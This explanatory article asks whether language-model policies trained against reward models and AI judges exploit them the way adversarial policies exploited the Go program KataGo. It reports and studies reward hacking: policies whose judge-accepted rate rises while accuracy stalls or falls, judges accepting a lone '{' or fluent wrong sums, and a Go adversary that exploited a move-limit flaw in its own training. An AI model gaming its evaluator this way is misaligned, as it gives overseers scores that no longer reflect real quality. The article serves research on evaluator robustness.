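# Do policies trained against reward models and AI judges exploit them as adversaries exploit game-playing AIs?

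## What does it mean for a policy to exploit a learned evaluator?

A policy exploits a learned evaluator when training raises the evaluator's score without raising the quality that the score is meant to measure. The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible output. The evaluator is a second trained model whose scores serve as the training signal. Developers of language models use learned evaluators where no program can check an output directly, as with summaries or medical advice. Such an evaluator can grade millions of responses, but it makes mistakes, and training rewards a high-scoring response whether or not it deserves its score.

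In a parallel case, researchers have trained agents called adversarial policies that beat superhuman Go programs by luring them into blunders, without playing Go well. How closely language model training resembles this case depends first on what the evaluators are and how training uses their scores.

### Reward models and judges

A reward model is a network that gives each response a single score, which it learns to do from comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and picked the one they preferred, and a model learned to predict their choices. For language models, people compare responses to the same prompt. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links scores to choices:

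P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A response that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 points has a 95% chance. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

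The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual reward model as a language model with one small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a number. Developers train the network to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the comparisons, which makes the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and every pair within a ranking became a comparison. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

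A reward model is trained only on the kinds of response that people compared, and it extrapolates to other kinds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even past the point where extra length adds nothing.

A judge is a language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to grade responses. In mathematics, it often receives a reference answer and decides whether the policy's answer matches, as in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026). Other judges work without a reference. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) gave the judge only a problem and a proposed solution, asked whether the final answer was correct, and computed the reward from how strongly the judge favored "Yes"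 over "No". Such a judge can only assess whether a solution looks right, unless it can solve the problem itself.

For open-ended questions, developers can give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had a judge mark each criterion as met or unmet, then divided the weight of the met criteria by the total weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With one criterion of each kind, a response that meets the essential and optional ones earns 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. If the judge wrongly credits the important criterion too, the same response earns 1.0. In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1.

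### How training uses the scores

The score that training maximizes is the proxy reward, and the quality it stands for is the gold reward. Reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle: the policy samples responses, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In its standard form the goal is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

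where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π produces, and π_start is the model as it was before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of how much more probable each response is under the new policy than under the old one, and averages over the new policy's responses. Suppose a strange response began with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and training has raised it to 1 in 2. Each time it occurs it carries a penalty of β × log(5,000), or about 8.5β, so it stays worthwhile only if the evaluator's extra score for it is larger than that. A large β therefore keeps the policy close to familiar text, where the evaluator had training data, while a small β leaves it freer to chase the score. The developers of InstructGPT added the penalty to limit overoptimization,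 meaning further training that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. Many experiments leave the penalty out, including those of Lyu and colleagues and Wang.

Best-of-n sampling uses the same scores without changing any weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy reward becomes the output. The KL divergence for this method is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Even a very large n shifts the output distribution only modestly by this measure, because every candidate comes from the original model.

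Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training against judges. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, often 8 or 16. GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

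GRPO uses only the evaluator's scores for the policy's sampled responses, not the evaluator's inner workings. It can therefore reinforce an error in the evaluator only after the policy happens to sample a response that triggers it.

### A worked example

In one problem from Wang's experiments, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task was to find the total. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters correctly worked out the individual counts as 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer.

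Suppose this answer is grouped with three others invented for this example, and the judge gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. The table compares the advantages computed from the judge's rewards with those computed from the gold reward, which here depends only on whether the total is right.

| Answer | Judge's reward | Advantage | Gold reward | Advantage under gold |
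|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41, all steps correct | 1 | +0.87 | 1 | +1.50 |
| 31, last sum wrong | 1 | +0.87 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 33, Quincy's 28 misread as 20 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 28, Quincy's pictures only | 0 | −0.87 | 0 | −0.50 |

The judge's rewards average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.58 (dividing by n − 1, as some implementations do), so each accepted answer gets an advantage of 0.5 / 0.58 = +0.87. GRPO now pushes the policy as hard toward the wrong answer as toward the right one, and less hard toward the right one than it would with the gold reward.

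The outcome is worse on a question that the policy cannot yet solve. If another rejected answer replaced the answer of 41, the answer of 31 would be the only one rewarded, with an advantage of +1.50. For groups of eight, Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of each accepted response as √(7(1 − q) / 8q), where q is the share of responses that the judge accepts. A lone accepted response gets 2.47, while each of six accepted responses gets 0.54. Wrongly accepting a response therefore has the largest effect when correct answers are rare.

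### Telling exploitation from noise and from improvement

Every grader makes errors, and a wrong acceptance amounts to exploitation only if the policy can learn to produce it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy verifiers, calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. Suppose a judge randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. Correct answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, so learning is slower, but training still favors correct answers and doesn't favor any particular kind of wrong answer over the others. If the judge instead accepts every solution with correct early steps and fluent prose, answers like the 31 above earn full reward every time, and training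 makes them more common.

Noise can still open a gap between proxy and gold reward, especially in best-of-n sampling, where the winning response tends to be one that the evaluator happened to overrate. Gao and colleagues analyze the case where the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed. The gold reward then rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in the proxy, equal to the variance of the gold reward divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy. A gold reward that rises more slowly than the proxy therefore does not prove that the evaluator has a systematic flaw. The evidence for a flaw is much stronger if the gold reward falls while the proxy rises, since noise of this kind cannot cause that.

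For these reasons, exploitation here means a rise in proxy reward since the start of training without a matching rise in gold reward. The baseline matters because an evaluator already makes mistakes on the untrained policy's outputs. Lyu and colleagues count a flaw as exploited only when the share of wrong but accepted responses of that type is at least five percentage points above its initial level in two consecutive tests. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) takes the rubric criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the last checkpoint and measures what fraction of them, by weight, a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejects. If the panel rejects none, the new credit reflects real improvement on the rubric.

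Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a stricter definition. For them, reward hacking requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy, since an evaluator that never tracked quality is not a proxy for it, and that optimization drive the true reward below the base policy's level. Wang's 1.5-billion-parameter policy illustrates the difference, if its starting version serves as the base policy. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of its answers to held-out problems rose from 66% to 78% while accuracy stayed at 61%. This is exploitation in the sense used here, but not reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. Under a weaker judge from the Llama family, acceptance rose from 65% to 93% and accuracy fell from 61% to 44%, which meets both definitions.

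Accuracy could also have stayed flat because the policy couldn't learn any more in so short a run. To check, Wang repeated the training with the gold label as the reward. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, so the judge was the reason this policy hadn't improved. A smaller policy, with half a billion parameters, showed no detectable gain even with the gold label, so its flat accuracy under the judge is little evidence about the judge.

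All of this depends on a trustworthy gold reward, but experimenters have to use substitutes. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. Lyu and colleagues used a rule that compares final answers, which agreed with a hand check on 195 of 200 responses. Wang inspected 300 accepted answers that the gold rule had marked wrong and found that the rule had parsed about 6% of them incorrectly. The choice of gold reward also determines which faults an experiment can detect. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel apply the same rubric as the training judge, which reveals the judge's mistakes but not important qualities that the rubric omits. To assess those qualities, they used judges that graded without a rubric.

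### Whether an exploit exists, how common it is and what it costs to find

An evaluator's exploit region is the set of outputs it scores far above their real quality. A claim that an evaluator "is exploitable" may mean any of three things, each with different evidence: that the region exists, that the policy's outputs often land in it, or that the policy can reach it with a practical amount of training.

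A policy that would exploit a given learned evaluator almost certainly exists. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. This proxy reward ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. They prove that if a policy may assign any probabilities to actions, a pair is unhackable only when one reward is constant or both rank all policies identically. No learned evaluator will meet that standard. But the theorem doesn't establish whether training ever arrives at a policy that exploits the evaluator.

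How much of a policy's output falls in the region has to be measured. For a given type of flawed response, Lyu and colleagues multiply the policy's propensity (how often it writes such a response before training) by the judge's false-positive rate (how often the judge accepts it). They call the product exposure. One of their judges accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems, yet only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses belonged to any of the 14 types of junk answer they studied, "{" included. Fluent wrong solutions are far more common. In Wang's experiment, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted about 22% of the larger policy's wrong answers before training began, and roughly half of that policy's sampled answers were wrong, so roughly one output in ten already lay in the region. Because junk answers are so rare, a judge can accept them and still do well on ordinary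 tests. The six judges that Lyu and colleagues tested on the policy's own answers reached balanced accuracies of 93% to 99%, but those answers almost never included a lone "{".

How hard an exploit is to find depends on that share and on the search method. If 1 output in 1,000 falls in the region, a best-of-4 draw contains one about 0.4% of the time and a best-of-1,000 draw 63% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the reward has to recur before the policy shifts. In the main runs where Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded examples of a flaw before exploitation took hold. Their original policy would have earned fewer than 0.03 such rewards per training step, even from a judge that accepted every junk answer. At that rate, 234 rewards would take more than 8,000 steps, and the runs lasted 300. The researchers had to fine-tune the policy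 to produce junk answers before it would learn to exploit the judge with them. A person who already suspects the flaw needs far less effort, since submitting "{" to the judge on 471 problems was enough to measure it.

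## What did the attacks on Go programs show about exploits?

The effort needed to find an exploit is unusually easy to measure in Go, because every game has a clear winner and anyone can run KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, against an opponent trained to beat it. Two studies of KataGo recorded how much computing power each attack needed, how often it won, and whether it still worked after attempts to fix the weakness.

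The method began with *Adversarial Policies* (2020), in which Gleave and colleagues trained agents to beat simulated humanoid robots in two-player contests. These agents could often win just by provoking small changes in the humanoids' movements. But the humanoids were less skilled than humans, which may be the only reason they were vulnerable.

Later work attacked much stronger programs. In *Approximate exploitability* (2022), Timbers and colleagues attacked a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Their adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica searched 800 positions per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that the replica with search was between a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman. Their own attacks targeted KataGo at settings where it is far stronger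 than any human.

### How to train an adversary against a frozen victim

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo picks its moves with a neural network that gives a probability to each possible move and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then uses the network to explore continuations, and the positions it searches before each move are called visits. KataGo's strongest network in 2022 was roughly as good as a top-100 European player without search, and superhuman with more than 128 visits per move.

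KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead used a procedure they call victim-play, in which a new network, the adversary, plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. Only the adversary's turns become training data, because the aim is to beat the victim, not to imitate it. During a game, the adversary can only place a stone or pass, like any player. Outside the game, the researchers could run the victim's network on any position, but they could not read its weights or compute gradients through it.

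The adversary also needs a different kind of search. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent will choose moves much as the program itself would, which is a poor guess when a weak adversary faces a strong victim. In adversarial tree search, whenever it is the victim's turn in an imagined line of play, the search draws a reply from the victim's own move probabilities. When it is the adversary's turn, the search follows the move with the highest value of

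average estimated result + α · p · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

where p is the probability that the adversary's network gives to the move, N counts the adversary's positions searched so far from the current point, and n counts those searched after the move in question. The second term favors promising moves that the search has barely explored, and α sets how much this matters. The adversary then usually plays the move it has explored most.

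This version treats the victim as if it never searched. A more accurate version runs the victim's full search at each of its turns, but the compute required grows in proportion to the number of visits in that search. The simpler version was enough for the main results.

The adversary started from random weights, which encouraged it to look for weaknesses instead of learning normal Go. But a random player loses almost every game against KataGo, so it has few wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum of networks that KataGo's developer had published from throughout KataGo's training. The adversary began against an early, weak network and moved to a stronger one each time its win rate passed 50%. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, the researchers increased the victim's visits in stages, up to 131,072. The adversary could also learn something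 from lost games, because its network had extra training targets, such as which player would own each point.

A stronger Go player would also beat KataGo, so a high win rate alone would not prove that the adversary had found an exploit. The researchers therefore looked for a non-transitive pattern, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. They also tracked how much compute the adversary's training used, to rule out an attack that consisted of training a better KataGo for longer.

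### The pass attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Under the computer rules KataGo trained on, an area doesn't count as territory if it contains any enemy stones, including those human players would agree to remove as dead. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, then the adversary passed and won on points.

The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated after its last move that it had a more than 99.5% chance of winning and a lead of about 135 points, but it lost by an average of 86 points once its opponent passed.

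KataGo lost under the rules it had been configured to use. Some observers suspected that it was following human conventions about dead stones, but Wang and colleagues had turned off the features that make it play this way. A neural network could evaluate the positions in these games, since the adversary's much smaller one predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%. The researchers think KataGo misevaluated the positions because they were so different from those in its self-play games.

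A small amount of search removed most of the weakness. At 16 visits, KataGo won at least 92% of games, even against the more accurate version of adversarial search. The researchers also added a rule to KataGo's code that forbids passing until its only remaining legal moves are inside its own secure territory, and the adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. But the rule created a new flaw. In a standoff called seki, whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move is often to pass. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs, forcing the patched program to play and lose its stones.

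### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, it found a much deeper weakness. The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed loop. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and captures it, and KataGo loses too many stones to recover. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the moves to save the loop.

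At 4,096 visits, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo and 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched version. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, or 10% based on a later study's higher estimate for KataGo.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network may pass information about liberties from stone to stone without detecting when the information has gone all the way around a loop. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. In experiments that fit this idea, changing the color of one stone to break a loop greatly altered many KataGo networks' evaluations of the board, even though the change hardly affected the real state of the game.

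More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but only to 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million, with 50 games played at each setting. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training against victims that searched more had also taught the adversary to hide its trap better. In the adversary's wins against the ten-million-visit victim, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for an older adversary facing a victim with far less search. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

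### Weak players that beat KataGo

The adversaries are poor at Go. A novice on the research team beat both. A public bot running the cyclic adversary played over 2,300 games on an online server and ranked at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. This test slightly favored the humans, since the adversary's search modeled its opponent as KataGo. But the adversary did badly even against some other versions of KataGo, so Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much.

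KataGo is still extremely strong in normal play. In July 2026 it played a three-game match in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, who received a two-stone handicap. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, but Shin still lost the first game, as 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) says the handicap was worth about 17 points and that Shin won the second game by 4.5 points after choosing a large corner opening that left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the third by 11.5 points, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). He won at least the second game by protecting his lead, with no sign of the cyclic trick.

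A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on the server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose against anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other top programs. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that the former world champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that humans can beat the best Go programs by playing in this seemingly stupid way, even after giving them nine stones. Ke's remark was not a test, but it agrees with the earlier games.

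The trained adversary did much worse than the human expert against other programs. Without retraining, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. Even these few wins are notable for such a weak player. A person can understand the weakness that the programs share and aim for it, but the adversary's network had learned the details of one victim's replies.

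### Three attempts at a defense

In December 2022 Wu began training KataGo on the cyclic attack by starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against a new KataGo network at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured loops but set them up slightly differently.

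*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defenses. It used the same victim-play method to attack each defended program with new adversaries.

**Training on set positions.** KataGo's December 2023 network had trained on cyclic positions for a year, but a new cyclic attack beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. A separate adversary found the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

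While learning the gift attack, the adversary also learned to exploit a flaw in its own training setup. Games that reached a move limit were scored as they stood, and the adversary prolonged games so that 59% of them reached the limit. Counting these games as losses cut the share to 22%, and a larger penalty cut it to zero.

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack no longer won any games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built a larger, oblong loop and won 75% of games against the May network.

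Tseng and colleagues trained the victim on full games against the latest adversary, rather than on fixed positions as Wu had. They then trained the adversary against the improved victim, and repeated this nine times. In each round, 18% of the victim's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, to preserve its general skill. With at least 16 visits per move in its search, the victim usually beat every adversary it had trained against. The final victim was slightly weaker at normal Go than the original KataGo but still superhuman.

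The defended program still lost to new attacks. The last adversary in the series, which the program had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The researchers also trained two adversaries that had not trained against the program's intermediate versions. One left many of its own stones open to capture while it built the loop, and won 81% of games at 512 visits with under 5% of the computing power used for the defended program. The other opened by passing several times and won 91%. But at 4,096 visits, these two won only 4% and 5%.

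KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods and combines the results, and this could plausibly make large loops hard to recognize. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a transformer, in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. It reached roughly the level of the best humans. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against it without retraining, and a retrained one won 78% at 65,536 visits. As the transformer trained, it became both stronger at Go and more vulnerable to the attack. The researchers see self-play as a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never lose because of a blind spot they share.

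The table gives the results for each defended program. Compute share is the adversary's training compute as a percentage of the victim's. The adversary's figure includes that of any earlier adversary it started from, and the nine-round victim's figure includes that of all the adversaries used to train it.

| Defended program | Attack | Win rate (victim's visits) | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
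| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, fixed inner shape | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, large loop | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine-round victim | Cyclic, last in the series | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine-round victim | Cyclic, stones open to capture | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% |
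| Nine-round victim | Cyclic, opening passes | 91% (512); 5% (4,096) | 9% |
| Transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The transformer's figure is so different because the researchers used little compute to train that program. Retraining the adversary against it took less compute than training the transformer.

### How hidden the exploits were

Many amateurs and professionals have practiced and analyzed games with KataGo since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited either weakness before they did. Loops of this kind are very rare in normal games, so years of ordinary use barely tested how KataGo handles them. The adversary could almost always produce one. Even in ten of its losses that the team's expert examined, it had built a loop or come within one stone of doing so. A flaw can therefore affect a tiny share of normal games and still come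 up in nearly every game against an opponent that steers toward it.

Stronger victims took more effort to exploit. An earlier KataGo network, taken from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to an opponent playing random legal moves when it played without search. Against the strongest 2022 network, also without search, a simple script that placed stones near the edge won 45% of games as white. No script worked well against the patched version. Finding the pass attack took about 20 GPU-days, or 20 days on a single Nvidia V100, a data-center chip released in 2017. The cyclic adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits after about 750 GPU-days of training and 94% after about 1,200. Its full training took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on one chip. That is far less compute than KataGo's own training used, but casual play would not have found the attack.

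Failing to find an exploit is weak evidence that none exists. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that beat victims using a lot of search. Success also depends on where the adversary starts. When Tseng and colleagues started one from KataGo's own weights, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, so already playing Go well did not help it find the exploit faster.

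Researchers have since looked for weaknesses in other games and with other methods. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for game situations that a fixed policy handles badly instead of training an adversary. In cooperative games, victim-play can produce adversaries that sabotage the game without revealing a weakness in the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found that an ordinary adversary in a coin-collecting game reduced every victim's score to zero by not collecting coins, but any policy paired with that adversary would fail. Adversaries restricted to behavior that makes sense with some possible partner did reveal real weaknesses, and training against them made policies more robust. Go doesn't have this sabotage problem, because an adversary can't win by ruining the game for both players.

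### What the defenses changed

The Go defenses reliably stopped the particular attacks they targeted, but did not fix the wider weakness. A human who can beat one version of the loop trick can almost certainly beat them all, because the answer is always to capture the small group inside before losing the loop. The networks did not generalize in this way, so a slightly different loop could work again.

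The defences made attacks harder. After the first round of training on set positions, the retrained adversary's win rate was still rising slowly when Wang and colleagues had to stop. They roughly extrapolated that it would have needed about 10,000 GPU-days to win 90% of games at 4,096 visits, around eight times as many as the original adversary needed to win 94% against the undefended program. Tseng and colleagues found that the successful attack on the December 2023 network nearly always used the same shape inside the loop, which suggests that fewer variants still worked. The team's expert needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the attack by hand at 512 visits.

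The nine-round defense had mixed results. Against the defended KataGo at 256 visits of search, a new adversary won over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had managed against the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits the new adversary stalled at a 4% win rate, whereas the original attack had quickly worked against victims that searched more. But the last adversary in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

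The compute needed for an attack also did not rise steadily with each fix. Starting from the same earlier adversary, the attack on KataGo's May 2024 network took another 293 GPU-days of training, while the attack on the less heavily defended December network had taken another 1,098. Tseng and colleagues attribute the longer December training to a slower curriculum and an unlucky choice of loop, rather than to a weaker defense in May.

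Learning to stop a known attack took much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, and that the main obstacle is the compute needed to produce them.

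## Where does the comparison between game opponents and evaluators hold, and where does it fail?

Several of the researchers who attacked KataGo worked at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute. In its essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI argues that the same kind of weakness threatens the training of other AI systems. The essay distinguishes the main system, which people will eventually use, from helpers, which train or check it. Reward models and judges are helpers. Training that rewards the main system for high scores from a helper also rewards any output the helper mistakenly scores highly, so exploiting the helper is part of what the main system is trained to do.

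The argument also depends on helpers making mistakes worth exploiting. FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system for a nontrivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. After about a decade of research on image classifiers, a leading defense still classified only 43% of images correctly under attacks that barely changed the pixels, compared with 74% of unaltered images. KataGo's losses suggested that superhuman skill wouldn't remove this vulnerability.

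The attacker can be simple. FAR.AI points out that the "adversary" may be stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to improve its score. The policy doesn't have to plan to deceive the evaluator, or even represent that an evaluator exists. Many algorithms that find adversarial images are far simpler than the classifiers they fool. But those algorithms usually compute gradients through the classifier, which show how each pixel affects its output. GRPO gets only a score from the judge for each finished response, so fooling a judge this way may be much harder than fooling an image classifier.

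The essay rates five approaches by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. The ability depends on its computing power and its access to the helper, which can range from a general idea of how the helper works to its full weights. The incentive is strongest when the helper's output is the training signal. FAR.AI calls the ratings subjective.

| Approach | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
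|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people supervise work that is hard to judge) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning (the model copies demonstrations) | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification (a model trained to imitate people tackles harder questions by consulting copies of itself) | High | Low | Medium |
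| Auditing tools (people test or inspect the model) | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A model that consults copies of itself is well placed to find their weaknesses, but it does better by avoiding questions that would make them fail. Auditing tools provide no training signal, though developers reintroduce some optimization pressure if they use the results to decide whether to stop a run or change its settings.

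The high risk rating for reward models combines a strong incentive to exploit them with only a medium ability to do so. The incentive follows from how training works. It is harder to say how often training reaches an exploit, because that depends on how closely the two settings match.

### What the settings share

In both settings, the target often stays fixed during training. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo while their adversary learned, and Lyu and colleagues froze their judges. If exploiting a flaw earns reward early in such a run, it will still earn reward later, so training can build on small gains.

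Both settings also allow many attempts. In each main run by Lyu and colleagues, the judge graded 76,800 responses (300 steps, 32 problems per step and eight responses per problem). The Go adversary had better access to its target, because its search could look up KataGo's move probabilities in any position it explored.

In both settings, an error by the target is worth as much as a real success. A win through KataGo's blunder counts as a full win, and a wrong answer that the judge accepts earns the same reward as a right one. Neither kind of exploit requires general skill. The Go adversaries lost to novices, and a policy can exploit a judge by writing "{" without doing any mathematics.

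### A trained starting point

The Go adversary started from random weights and could develop any legal style of play. A language model starts with habits from its earlier training, and developers often add a KL penalty to keep it close to them. Both make strange exploits less likely. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) explains that a reward can only choose among answers the model already gives. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy that hardly ever wrote junk answers against a judge known to accept them. Only 5 of its 76,800 responses were junk, and it never learned the exploit.

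To test whether the policy's starting habits were the reason, they planted 14 types of junk answer in its fine-tuning data at different rates, then counted how often the policy came to exploit each type across 24 runs with four judges. It did so in 0 of 112 cases when a type made up 0.3% of the data, 2 of 112 at 1.2%, and 7 of 112 at 4%. This trend just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). But in six later runs with only two types planted, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the data, the policy exploited the judge every time.

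Starting from a model trained on human text also makes other exploits more likely, because such a model often makes fluent, plausible mistakes. In Wang's experiments on arithmetic problems, judges accepted more of the policies' answers as training went on, but average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. A trained model is therefore less likely than a Go adversary to discover a bizarre exploit, but it can exploit a judge that misses ordinary mistakes by making the kinds of mistakes it already makes.

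How often a policy uses an exploit at the start of training does not fully determine how soon the exploit becomes common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems whose tests had loopholes. A policy that used a loophole more often at the start could still take longer to use it in half its responses. Generating more responses per problem could shorten that time, probably because rare exploits had more chances to appear. The graders were programs, not learned evaluators, but the policies learned from their own samples by GRPO, as policies trained against learned evaluators can.

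### Reward for good answers

A Go adversary is too weak to beat KataGo through good play, so it wins only when KataGo blunders. A language model can earn reward either by answering well or by exploiting its evaluator. This makes exploitation less likely on tasks the model can already do, because training can reinforce good answers instead.

In GRPO, a flawed type of response becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's responses in general. If f is the first acceptance rate and q the second, the flaw's average advantage is roughly

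(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Early in training, the more vulnerable judges in Lyu and colleagues' study accepted around 20% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. At those rates, a flaw that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an average advantage of +1.0 on hard problems, so training would strongly reinforce it there. On easy problems its average advantage is −0.08, and training would slightly discourage it.

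The runs followed this pattern, with exploitation taking hold in 7 of 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 matching runs on easy ones. The two sets of problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. But Deng and colleagues saw something similar in programming, where training on easy problems first led to earlier exploitation than many other orders. This was possibly because correct solutions became rare once only hard problems were left.

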